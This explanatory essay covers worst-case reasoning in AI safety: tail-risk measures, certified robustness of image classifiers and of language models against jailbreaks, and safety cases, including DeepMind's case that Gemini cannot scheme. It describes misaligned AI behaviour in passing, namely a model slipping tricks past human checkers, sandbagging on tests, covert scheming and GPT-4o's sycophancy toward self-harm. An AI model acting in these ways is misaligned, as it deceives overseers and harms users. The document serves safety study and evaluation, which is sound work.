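# When worst-case reasoning guides AI safety decisions and when it only persuades

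## What a worst case is and how it can change a decision

Worst-case reasoning means judging an option by the greatest loss it could cause rather than the loss it usually causes. Cryptographers and algorithm designers use it routinely. In AI safety, it appears in proofs about image classifiers, in the tests companies run before releasing a model, in proposals for regulation, and in public warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Some of these arguments determine what people build, test, release or ban. Others persuade an audience without changing the decision. An argument that only persuades may still have a true conclusion. People who doubt AI risk also use worst cases, for instance when they argue from the worst thing a regulation might do.

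A worst case is the outcome with the greatest loss within a stated set of possibilities, so changing the set can change the worst case. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, compares two programs for sorting a list of n entries. InsertionSort needs a number of steps proportional to n if the list is already in order, but can need a number proportional to n² if it isn't. MergeSort needs about n log n steps either way. For 1,000 entries, InsertionSort needs very roughly 1,000 steps if the list is in order and up to 1,000,000 if it isn't, while MergeSort needs very roughly 10,000. InsertionSort therefore has the better worst case if the set contains only lists already in order, but MergeSort does if the set contains every list.

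In AI safety, the set usually comes from a threat model, which is a statement of who or what might cause harm, with what resources and by what route. The worst case for an AI model depends on whether the threat is a lone novice asking it questions through a chatbot or a funded group that can retrain it.

### Average, percentile and maximum

Suppose option A has a 70% chance of a loss of 1, a 29% chance of a loss of 2 and a 1% chance of a loss of 50. Option B always leads to a loss of 3.

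| Measure | Option A | Option B | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.78 | 3 | A |
| 95th percentile | 2 | 3 | A |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 11.6 | 3 | B |
| Maximum | 50 | 3 | B |

The 95th percentile is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below at least 95% of the time. For option A that is 2, and it would still be 2 if the rare loss were 50 million. The mean of the worst 5% does reflect the rare loss, because a fifth of those cases are losses of 50 and the rest are losses of 2. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for comparing the social harms of language models, uses this kind of average as its main safety measure. Choosing by the bottom row is called maximin, and people tend to defend it for Knightian uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them.

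The maximum does not depend on probability. If the chance of the 50 fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, the bottom row would stay the same. It changes only if someone removes the 50 from the set, and then option A is better on every row. So judgements of likelihood still affect the result through the choice of set, and a person who dismisses a worst case as far-fetched is often proposing a smaller set.

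A percentile also becomes less reassuring the more often the gamble is repeated. Over 100 independent runs of option A, the chance of at least one loss of 50 is about 63%, and over 1,000 runs it is above 99.99%. Language models answer billions of queries a day, so even rare worst-case behaviours will occur, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out.

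In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned this into a forecasting method. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. The most dangerous of 100 queries should be near the 99th percentile of those probabilities, and the most dangerous of 10,000 near the 99.99th. They fitted a curve to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. In trials with requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, they used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new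 kind of query.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that research on alignment (getting AI systems to act compatibly with human values) should bound worst cases instead of reporting averages, because a 0.1% failure rate that would look excellent elsewhere could still include a catastrophe. Aircraft designers, by comparison, accept that a crash is possible and aim to keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. Navaie offers this figure only as an analogy, since alignment has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate such a probability.

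### Bounds from proof and bounds from search

Anyone who bases a decision on the maximum loss over a set still has to estimate that maximum. One way is to try many members of the set and record the largest loss found. The true worst case is at least that bad, so this search gives a lower bound. The other way is to prove that no member's loss exceeds some value, which gives an upper bound.

Suppose a company will cancel a launch if the worst possible loss exceeds 10. If a search finds a possible loss of 12, the company cancels. If the search finds nothing above 2, the company still can't tell whether to launch, because the search may have missed a loss of 50. A proven upper limit on the loss can justify launching but not cancelling. A limit of 8 is low enough to launch, but a limit of 80 doesn't decide the question, because the true maximum might be 5.

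The gap between the bounds can be wide. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a small image classifier on which a search found attacks that caused an error rate of about 15%. The paper's certificate, a proof covering every attack in the permitted set, capped the error rate at 35%. A different method of proof gave a cap of 99% for the same network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a loose certificate may fail to show that a robust model is robust.

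Developers mostly have to search for a large language model's worst case by testing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound, so most evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case. OpenAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise treats any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The Consensus gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Testers can raise the lower bound by removing the model's habit of refusing, giving it tools, or slightly altering its weights. Even so, the Consensus concludes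 that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst case. Navaie gives a reason to expect this to last, which is that the possible inputs are effectively unlimited and no finite set of tests can cover them.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

Outside security, judging a set by its worst member can mislead. Worst-case analysis treats the input as though an enemy had chosen it after studying the algorithm, which Roughgarden calls "rather paranoid" except in security applications. His best-known example of a misleading worst case is the simplex method, a 1940s procedure for optimising under linear constraints that routinely solves problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially, so a worst-case ranking puts it below the ellipsoid method, which is not competitive with it in practice.

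Alignment researchers often make the assumption anyway. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris separated six reasons for doing so. He had just noticed a mistake that came from confusing two of them.

One reason to consider the worst case is that an opponent is optimising against you. Suppose ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks. Shlegeris expects the AI to find a trick they miss. Harmful actions may be a tiny share of all possible actions, but that doesn't make them unlikely if the AI is searching for them. A critic who calls such an action far-fetched can be right that it is strange, and we should still expect it. To rebut the argument, the critic has to show that nothing is selecting for harm, or that harmful actions do not exist or are too hard to find.

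The argument is different when the selection process is indifferent and most of the available possibilities are bad. Some researchers argue that training will probably produce a misaligned model because most of the models it could find are misaligned. The training algorithm is not aiming at a bad model, though, so if half of the models it might find were aligned, the odds would be even. The reply to the charge that this outcome is far-fetched is that bad models make up a large share of the possibilities. Shlegeris had confused this kind of argument with the kind that assumes an adversary. The difference matters in practice. Blocking half of a hostile AI's routes achieves little because it can take another, whereas halving the share of bad models that training might produce roughly halves the danger.

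Researchers may also assume the worst because they want a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they don't believe this of most messages, because a method that works under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. Researchers who reason this way can grant that a scenario is surprisingly bad and still want to solve it, as long as nobody has shown that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible.

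The argument from effort is that work should go where it makes the most difference. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steepest in the middle, in the gap between progress made and progress needed. The slope at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the odds of catastrophe are even and about 0.01 when they are 1% or 99%, so a small amount of progress helps most at even odds. A person who puts the overall risk at 10% therefore has reason to work on worlds that are worse than expected, and a person who puts it at 90% has reason to work on worlds that are better than expected. Someone told that a worst case is far-fetched can agree and reply that work on it still makes more difference. One commenter sensibly added that if everybody else is already working on the even-odds worlds, the neglected ones may deserve the effort.

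A failure that probably won't happen can also be worth preventing because it is one of many. Shlegeris does not think it likely that a terrorist will join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison the data, but guesses that there are perhaps a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If a hundred independent failures each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. At 0.1% each, the chance is still nearly 10%.

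The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people plan too optimistically. The post gives no reply for this one. The natural reply would be to show how often comparable plans have gone worse than forecast. If they rarely have, the argument would fail.

Mary Phuong suggested separating two questions, when to believe that things will go badly and when to concentrate on the worlds where they do. Evidence that an outcome is unlikely weakens the claim that it will happen, but may not weaken the case for a general solution or for high-leverage work. A reviewer complained that the post lists verbal responses without showing any deep difference between the arguments. I think the reviewer is right that the post doesn't explain the difference, but there is one, because a different discovery would defeat each argument.

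### When the worst case is unsolvable

A pessimistic assumption can make a problem impossible to solve, and commenters on Shlegeris's post objected that in machine learning it usually does. They cited the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another. A learner has to assume that new data will resemble old data in some way. If the set of worlds considered includes every possible one, it will include some where that assumption fails, and no learner does well in all of them. One commenter preferred to assume the worst about a single part of the situation and something milder about the rest.

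Another commenter replied that good predictions are impossible in the worst case, but that low worst-case regret is still a sensible goal. Regret is the gap between how well a learner did and how well some comparison policy would have done on the same inputs. A program that predicts 1,000 fair coin flips will get about 500 wrong, but its regret is small because any fixed rule would also get about 500 wrong, give or take a few dozen.

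In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano worked out what this could mean for AI. The goal is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, within a bound on the order of ρk√T. Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. If ρ and k are both 1, the bound allows a total shortfall of around 100 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions it allows around 0.001 per decision, and the average keeps shrinking towards zero as T grows. Mathematicians can prove such a bound for a well-behaved (convex) class of learning problems, but Christiano argues only that something similar is reasonable to expect for neural networks. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

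Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start from that weakness. Most regret guarantees add up the payoffs from each round, which makes sense if a later success can make up for an earlier mistake. For irreparable mistakes, Plaut et al. multiply the payoffs instead, treating each one as the chance of getting through that round without catastrophe. A system with a 99.9% chance in every round has an excellent average payoff but only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

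Suppose the system can also ask a mentor what to do. In general, an algorithm will still either keep asking constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But both the regret and the rate of asking can fall towards zero if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that a learner could master in the ordinary setting, and if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. This is still a worst-case guarantee, but it covers only the cases that meet those two conditions.

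### Four questions to put to a worst case

Whether a worst case did any work in a decision comes down to four questions:

1. What set of possibilities did people consider?
2. How did they find its worst member, or put a bound on it?
3. Which action would follow from which result?
4. Could the result have been different?

In this report, a worst case is constraining if some possible finding would have led to a different action. This test is specific to the report, and the field has not adopted it as a standard.

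The fourth question is the easiest to overlook. If the company that promises to cancel its launch over a loss above 10 gives testers one afternoon and a version of the model that refuses most of their requests, it has a rule, a threshold and a test, but the testers have almost no chance of finding a loss that would stop the launch. Nor can the test change the position of an opponent who would demand cancellation whatever the testers reported.

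## Proven robustness bounds for image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Someone who knows how a typical classifier works can change its answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that these alterations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still fail when someone tries to fool it.

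The set of possibilities here is every image within a chosen distance ε of the original, known as a ball of radius ε. The distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Because the set is unusually precise, researchers can search for the worst case and sometimes also prove an upper bound on it.

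### Training against the worst alteration

Developers ordinarily train a classifier by adjusting its parameters until its average loss on the training images is low. To make it robust, they can use the worst version of each image instead. They look for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the alteration and ‖δ‖ is its size. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move against one image, and the outer minimum is the developer's best response to it.

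In practice the two steps alternate. An attack program searches for the δ that raises the current network's loss most, and the training program then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on that altered image. The attack program usually computes which small pixel change would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, moves back into the ball if it has stepped outside, and repeats. It can get stuck at a local peak, where every small step lowers the loss even though a higher peak exists elsewhere in the ball.

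The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, which can misdirect training. Suppose the search finds a loss of 0.4 for network A and 0.6 for network B, while the true maxima are 2.0 and 0.7. A developer who relies on the search will choose A, whose weakness is worse but harder to find. Something like this has happened repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues list several teams that used more skilful attacks to break defences that had seemed to work.

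A certificate avoids the problem because it covers the whole ball at once. Two kinds now dominate the work on larger image classifiers.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that takes a vote. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common answer. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, the alteration has little effect on the vote.

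Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how little. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the second most common. The vote cannot change for any alteration smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

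The proof also uses a worst case over classifiers. Suppose there are only two classes, all we know is that 90% of the noisy copies come out as "cat", and the attacker shifts the image by δ. Of all the classifiers that fit what we know, the one that gives "cat" least often on noisy copies of the shifted image has a flat boundary between its two classes, at right angles to the shift. Its share of "cat" falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 leaves 61%, so "cat" still wins. A shift of 0.64 leaves 50%, and a shift of 0.8 leaves about 38%. Every other classifier that fits what we know gives "cat" at least as often, so the guarantee holds for the real one, whatever its internal structure. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from those probabilities alone.

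Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false. Large radii need very large samples. With σ = 0.5 and all copies in agreement, 100 copies justify a radius of only about 0.75, and 100,000 justify about 1.9. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds in 2019. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times from calculating the effect of the noise with a locally linear approximation of the network.

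Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more noisy copies of each image. The second point seems overstated, because when all the copies agree, cutting the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number needed to certify the same radius. The thousands of runs that smoothing already needs per image are the more serious obstacle.

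### Lipschitz networks

The other approach needs only one run. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. A classifier outputs a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. If a change to the image can't move the scores far enough for another class to overtake the highest, the answer stays the same.

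Brau and colleagues certify a radius equal to the score margin (the gap between the top two scores) divided by L√2, where L is the classifier's Lipschitz constant. With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the radius is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The √2 appears because an attacker can lower the top score and raise the runner-up at the same time. Changing the image by 0.71 moves the list of scores by at most 0.71. The attacker closes the gap fastest by splitting that movement equally, lowering the top score by 0.5 and raising the runner-up by 0.5, which exactly closes the margin of 1.

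For an ordinary network, the formula is valid but almost useless. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe value for L, but the product grows quickly. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, so the same margin of 1 certifies a radius of only about 0.0007. The network's true constant may be far lower, but it is hard to calculate. Researchers therefore build every layer to have a constant of at most 1, often using matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and then train the network to produce large margins.

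A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the classifier's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one small image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network is certified to give the same answer for any change to the image up to a distance of about 0.24.

### Accuracy and cost

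Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and can certify to a chosen radius. The table shows results on two standard test sets, CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. The recent smoothing results come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), whose method uses an image-generating model to remove most of the added noise before classifying the image.

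| Image set and radius | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Smoothing (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
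| ImageNet, 1.0 | Smoothing, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Smoothing, 2025 (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | Smoothing, 2025 (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 68% | 29% |

Smoothing is well ahead on photographs and has improved a lot since 2019. But the recent ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, because certification is so slow. A result of 64 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 55% and 73%.

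Both methods reduce ordinary accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) started from a classifier that was right on 88.6% of ImageNet photographs. One smoothed version was right on 70%, 60% or 48%, depending on the amount of noise. A company that adopted it would lose between 19 and 41 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images in exchange for a guarantee about altered ones, which is a poor trade if nobody is attacking the system. More training data raises certified accuracy, but Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about five points.

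Certificates of both kinds can be loose. An exact verifier would avoid this by either proving that the ball contains no adversarial example or finding one. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of artificial neuron. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Each ReLU is either on or off, and a verifier may have to consider the combinations of these states, which number about 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs.

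NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and good verifiers avoid checking most of the combinations on many real networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as "an open problem". Their competition gives a verifier 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for running out of time and −150 for a wrong answer.

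False proofs occur because theorems are about exact numbers and computers round them. Earlier editions of the competition allowed a small numerical tolerance, so the judges could have to accept both one verifier's proof of a property and another's refutation of it. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026. Brau and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which researchers found flaws in a published certifier's code that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples inside that radius. A common shortcut for estimating L also tends to underestimate it. If the true constant is 1.5 and the program uses 1, it will report a radius of 0.71 when only 0.47 is justified.

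### Certificates for language models

Language models are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce something it would normally refuse to. Several groups have tried to certify models against them. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the first such formal certificate was SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the results. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack will probably stop working.

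Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, instead delete random parts from copies of the prompt and take a majority vote over the results. In a simplified example, a prompt has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each copy keeps 10 of them at random. If an attacker changes 5 tokens, about 58% of the copies will contain none of the changed ones, so the attacker can influence at most 42% of the votes. If at least 92% of the copies of the original prompt led to a refusal, a majority will still lead to a refusal after the attack. If the attacker changes 20 tokens, only about 10% of the copies will contain none of them, and the guarantee no longer holds.

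On Llama-3, Cheng and colleagues report that their method cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% comes from running attacks, so it is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The certificate covers only limited edits to a given prompt, so it doesn't apply when someone writes a completely new jailbreak, possibly spread over a long conversation. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* cites evidence that manipulation over several turns raises success rates by up to 32 percentage points. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) attempts to extend certificates to conversations.

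The Lipschitz approach is even harder to apply to language models because they rely on attention, an operation that lets each token affect how the model processes the others. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer (the type of network behind these models) certified at radii comparable to those for older image networks. Certificates for language models exist, but none of them bounds the harm a model could do across all the prompts people might write.

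### What a stable prediction leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their main objection is that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. They illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same output, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.75 to "stop sign" for every image. With noise of 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies every image to a radius of about 0.34, although the true radius is infinite.

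Brau and colleagues accept that a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image will stay confidently wrong throughout the certified ball, but they reply that researchers don't judge classifiers by stability alone. Certified accuracy counts an image only if the answer is also correct, so a constant classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. A certified accuracy of 64% at radius 1 means that an attacker who stays within that radius cannot push the error rate on those test images above 36%, apart from the small chance of a false certificate.

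I think this reply works for a test set, where people know the right answers, but not for a single new image. A car that certifies its reading of a road sign has no label to compare it with and no way to check whether the image is the original. The certificate still helps against small attacks. If the car certifies the received image to a radius of 1 and the attacker changed the original by less than 1, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the car would have read it the same way. If the attacker changed it by more, the car may have a valid certificate for a wrong reading.

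A certificate covers only changes inside the ball, and Cullen and colleagues point out that attackers have no reason to stay there. Attackers can use a different measure of distance, or make geometric changes such as rotating the image. A standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values. Brightening each of them by 2 levels out of 255 would be almost impossible to see, but it moves the image by a distance of about 3, where the best certified accuracy in the table is 29%. A certificate for radius 1 doesn't cover that change, though the classifier might still label the brightened image correctly. Researchers can write separate certificates for brightness or rotation, but they have to think of each threat first.

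Cullen and colleagues worry that buyers will hear "guaranteed" and stop looking for other attacks, which would make certification a form of "security theater". The risk is real, but it comes from how people describe the guarantee. A buyer who knows the radius and the distance measure can decide whether both fit the expected attacker.

### Looking for a decision that a certificate settled

A robustness bound could constrain a decision. If a buyer required 60% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, the smoothed classifier from 2025 would qualify based on its reported score, and the Lipschitz classifier would not. A short search found no buyer, regulator or deployed system with such a requirement, though it may have missed some.

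ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is an international standard that covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. According to its introduction, statistics can demonstrate robustness, but proving it "requires some form of formal analysis". The standard's abstract describes a methodology and mentions no radius or accuracy that a product must reach.

Aviation comes closest to using proven bounds in safety decisions. Engineers want to use neural networks in ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system, because its decision tables are too large for the computers on board. A wrong instruction could turn a pilot towards the other aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in its guidance, asks for evidence that a network is stable across its entire operating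 range, which testing alone cannot provide. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved ten safety properties of early networks for this system, which had about 300 neurons each.

A design called a Safety Net goes further by using the result of the check to determine what the aircraft does. In the original version, engineers divided a reduced set of possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verification software to test whether the network agreed with the decision table throughout each one. The system would use the network in boxes where the software proved agreement, and would store and use the table entries for the rest. The design also avoids stable but wrong answers, because the table supplies the right answer for every encounter.

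Christensen and colleagues simplified the check by testing every point on a fine grid, without verifying the regions between the points. Their networks matched at least 97% of the table entries, and small tables covered the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. They ran it on simplified open-source versions of the collision-avoidance software. The full software's tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

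## Safety cases that argue a model cannot do serious harm

Nobody can yet prove a limit on the harm a language model could do, so a developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release must argue from tests and other evidence. A safety case is a structured, written argument, backed by such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Suppose engineers claim that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. Their evidence is load tests on sample beams, and their argument is that the beams in the bridge are as strong as the samples. A reviewer points out that the samples came from a different steelworks, which is a reason to doubt the claim even if every test went well. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater. They are supposed to list the known defeaters in the safety case and either answer them or justify accepting the remaining risk.

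### The worst accident a plant must withstand

Safety cases come from the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire and released radioactive material. The government then created a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the industry's formal introduction of safety cases to 1965. The law still requires them. A site licence obliges the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety and to review it periodically, according to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), so an operator without one can't lawfully proceed.

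Much of a nuclear safety case concerns design-basis accidents, the worst faults and outside events that engineers must design the plant to withstand safely. A design-basis accident is a worst case only within limits that somebody has to choose. For natural hazards, British practice is to include events severe enough to be expected only once in 10,000 years. A plant that runs for 40 years then has about a 0.4% chance of meeting something worse. Among 400 such plants in different places, the chance that at least one does is about 80%.

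The operator of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had assessed the plant against a tsunami of about 6 metres. The tsunami of March 2011 reached about 14 metres and flooded the emergency power supplies, and three reactors melted down. An engineer could have correctly shown that the plant would survive every tsunami in the assessed set, and it would still have failed. ONR also expects operators to prepare for "severe accidents" beyond the design basis, with equipment and procedures that can stop an accident from getting worse or limit its consequences.

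The worst case in the set may not be the main danger either. The historian Thomas Wellock, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), says a large US study of reactor safety in the 1970s found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events. These included small coolant leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once. The design-basis accident contributed much less.

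### From the top claim to a test score

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as an argument that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". The developer makes the worst-case assumption that the model or its users will try to cause harm, and relies entirely on evidence about what the model can do.

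Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for hacking. They came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. They tested no real model, but their template shows how a developer could get from a broad claim to a test score:

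1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model would not make people more effective at known kinds of cyberattack, even without safeguards.
3. It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
4. It scores below a set limit on two groups of hacking exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
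5. In a particular test, with serious efforts to bring out its abilities, it scored below that limit.

Each step replaces a claim that is hard to test with a narrower one, so each needs its own justification. Step 3 is one threat model, combining an attacker, a method and a target. A developer could write hundreds of these, and Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the routes to harm that demand the least skill. If the model can't help with those, they reason, it probably can't help with harder ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. A model might fail at something an apprentice learns in a week but be very good at reading a million lines of code.

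The exercises in step 4 are proxy tasks, which stand in for the real ability because developers cannot test it by letting a model attack a power station. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. A program can mark the answers instantly. To set the limit, the developer needs to know how well people do on the same challenges without the model.

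Suppose non-experts with an internet search solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. The developer sets the limit at 25%, and the model scores 15%. The gap between 25% and 40% is a margin for better elicitation, which means getting more out of the same model with better prompts, tools or extra training. If better elicitation later doubles the score to 30%, the model will still be below apprentice level, but if it triples the score to 45%, the margin will have been too small. Goemans and colleagues recommend "sufficiently conservative" limits because attackers may keep their best techniques secret, and a state may have better training data than the testers. They don't say how large the margin should be.

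The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can train the model on worked examples of the task to bring out an ability it is hiding. This can fail if the examples are poor or the model doesn't learn from them.

If all of this holds, the 15% score supports the claim about the exercises, which supports the claim about apprentices, and so on up to the top claim. At least on paper, this worst case constrains the developer, because a score of 30% in the original test would have broken the argument despite being below apprentice level. The developer would then have needed safeguards and a different argument.

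New kinds of attack need separate treatment because developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of. The template relies on the developer to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears and take the model offline if necessary. A developer who has published a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can't take it offline. Even for other models, these measures only limit the harm after an attack has begun, so they don't establish the template's claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks".

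### What Gemini's test results confirmed

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model inside the company would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked both, though the argument requires only that it lack one.

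Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months checking this argument, as they describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
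| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show awareness of its situation on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

DeepMind ran eleven tests of awareness, but nine were variations on one problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs. Barrett and colleagues therefore count about three distinct tests.

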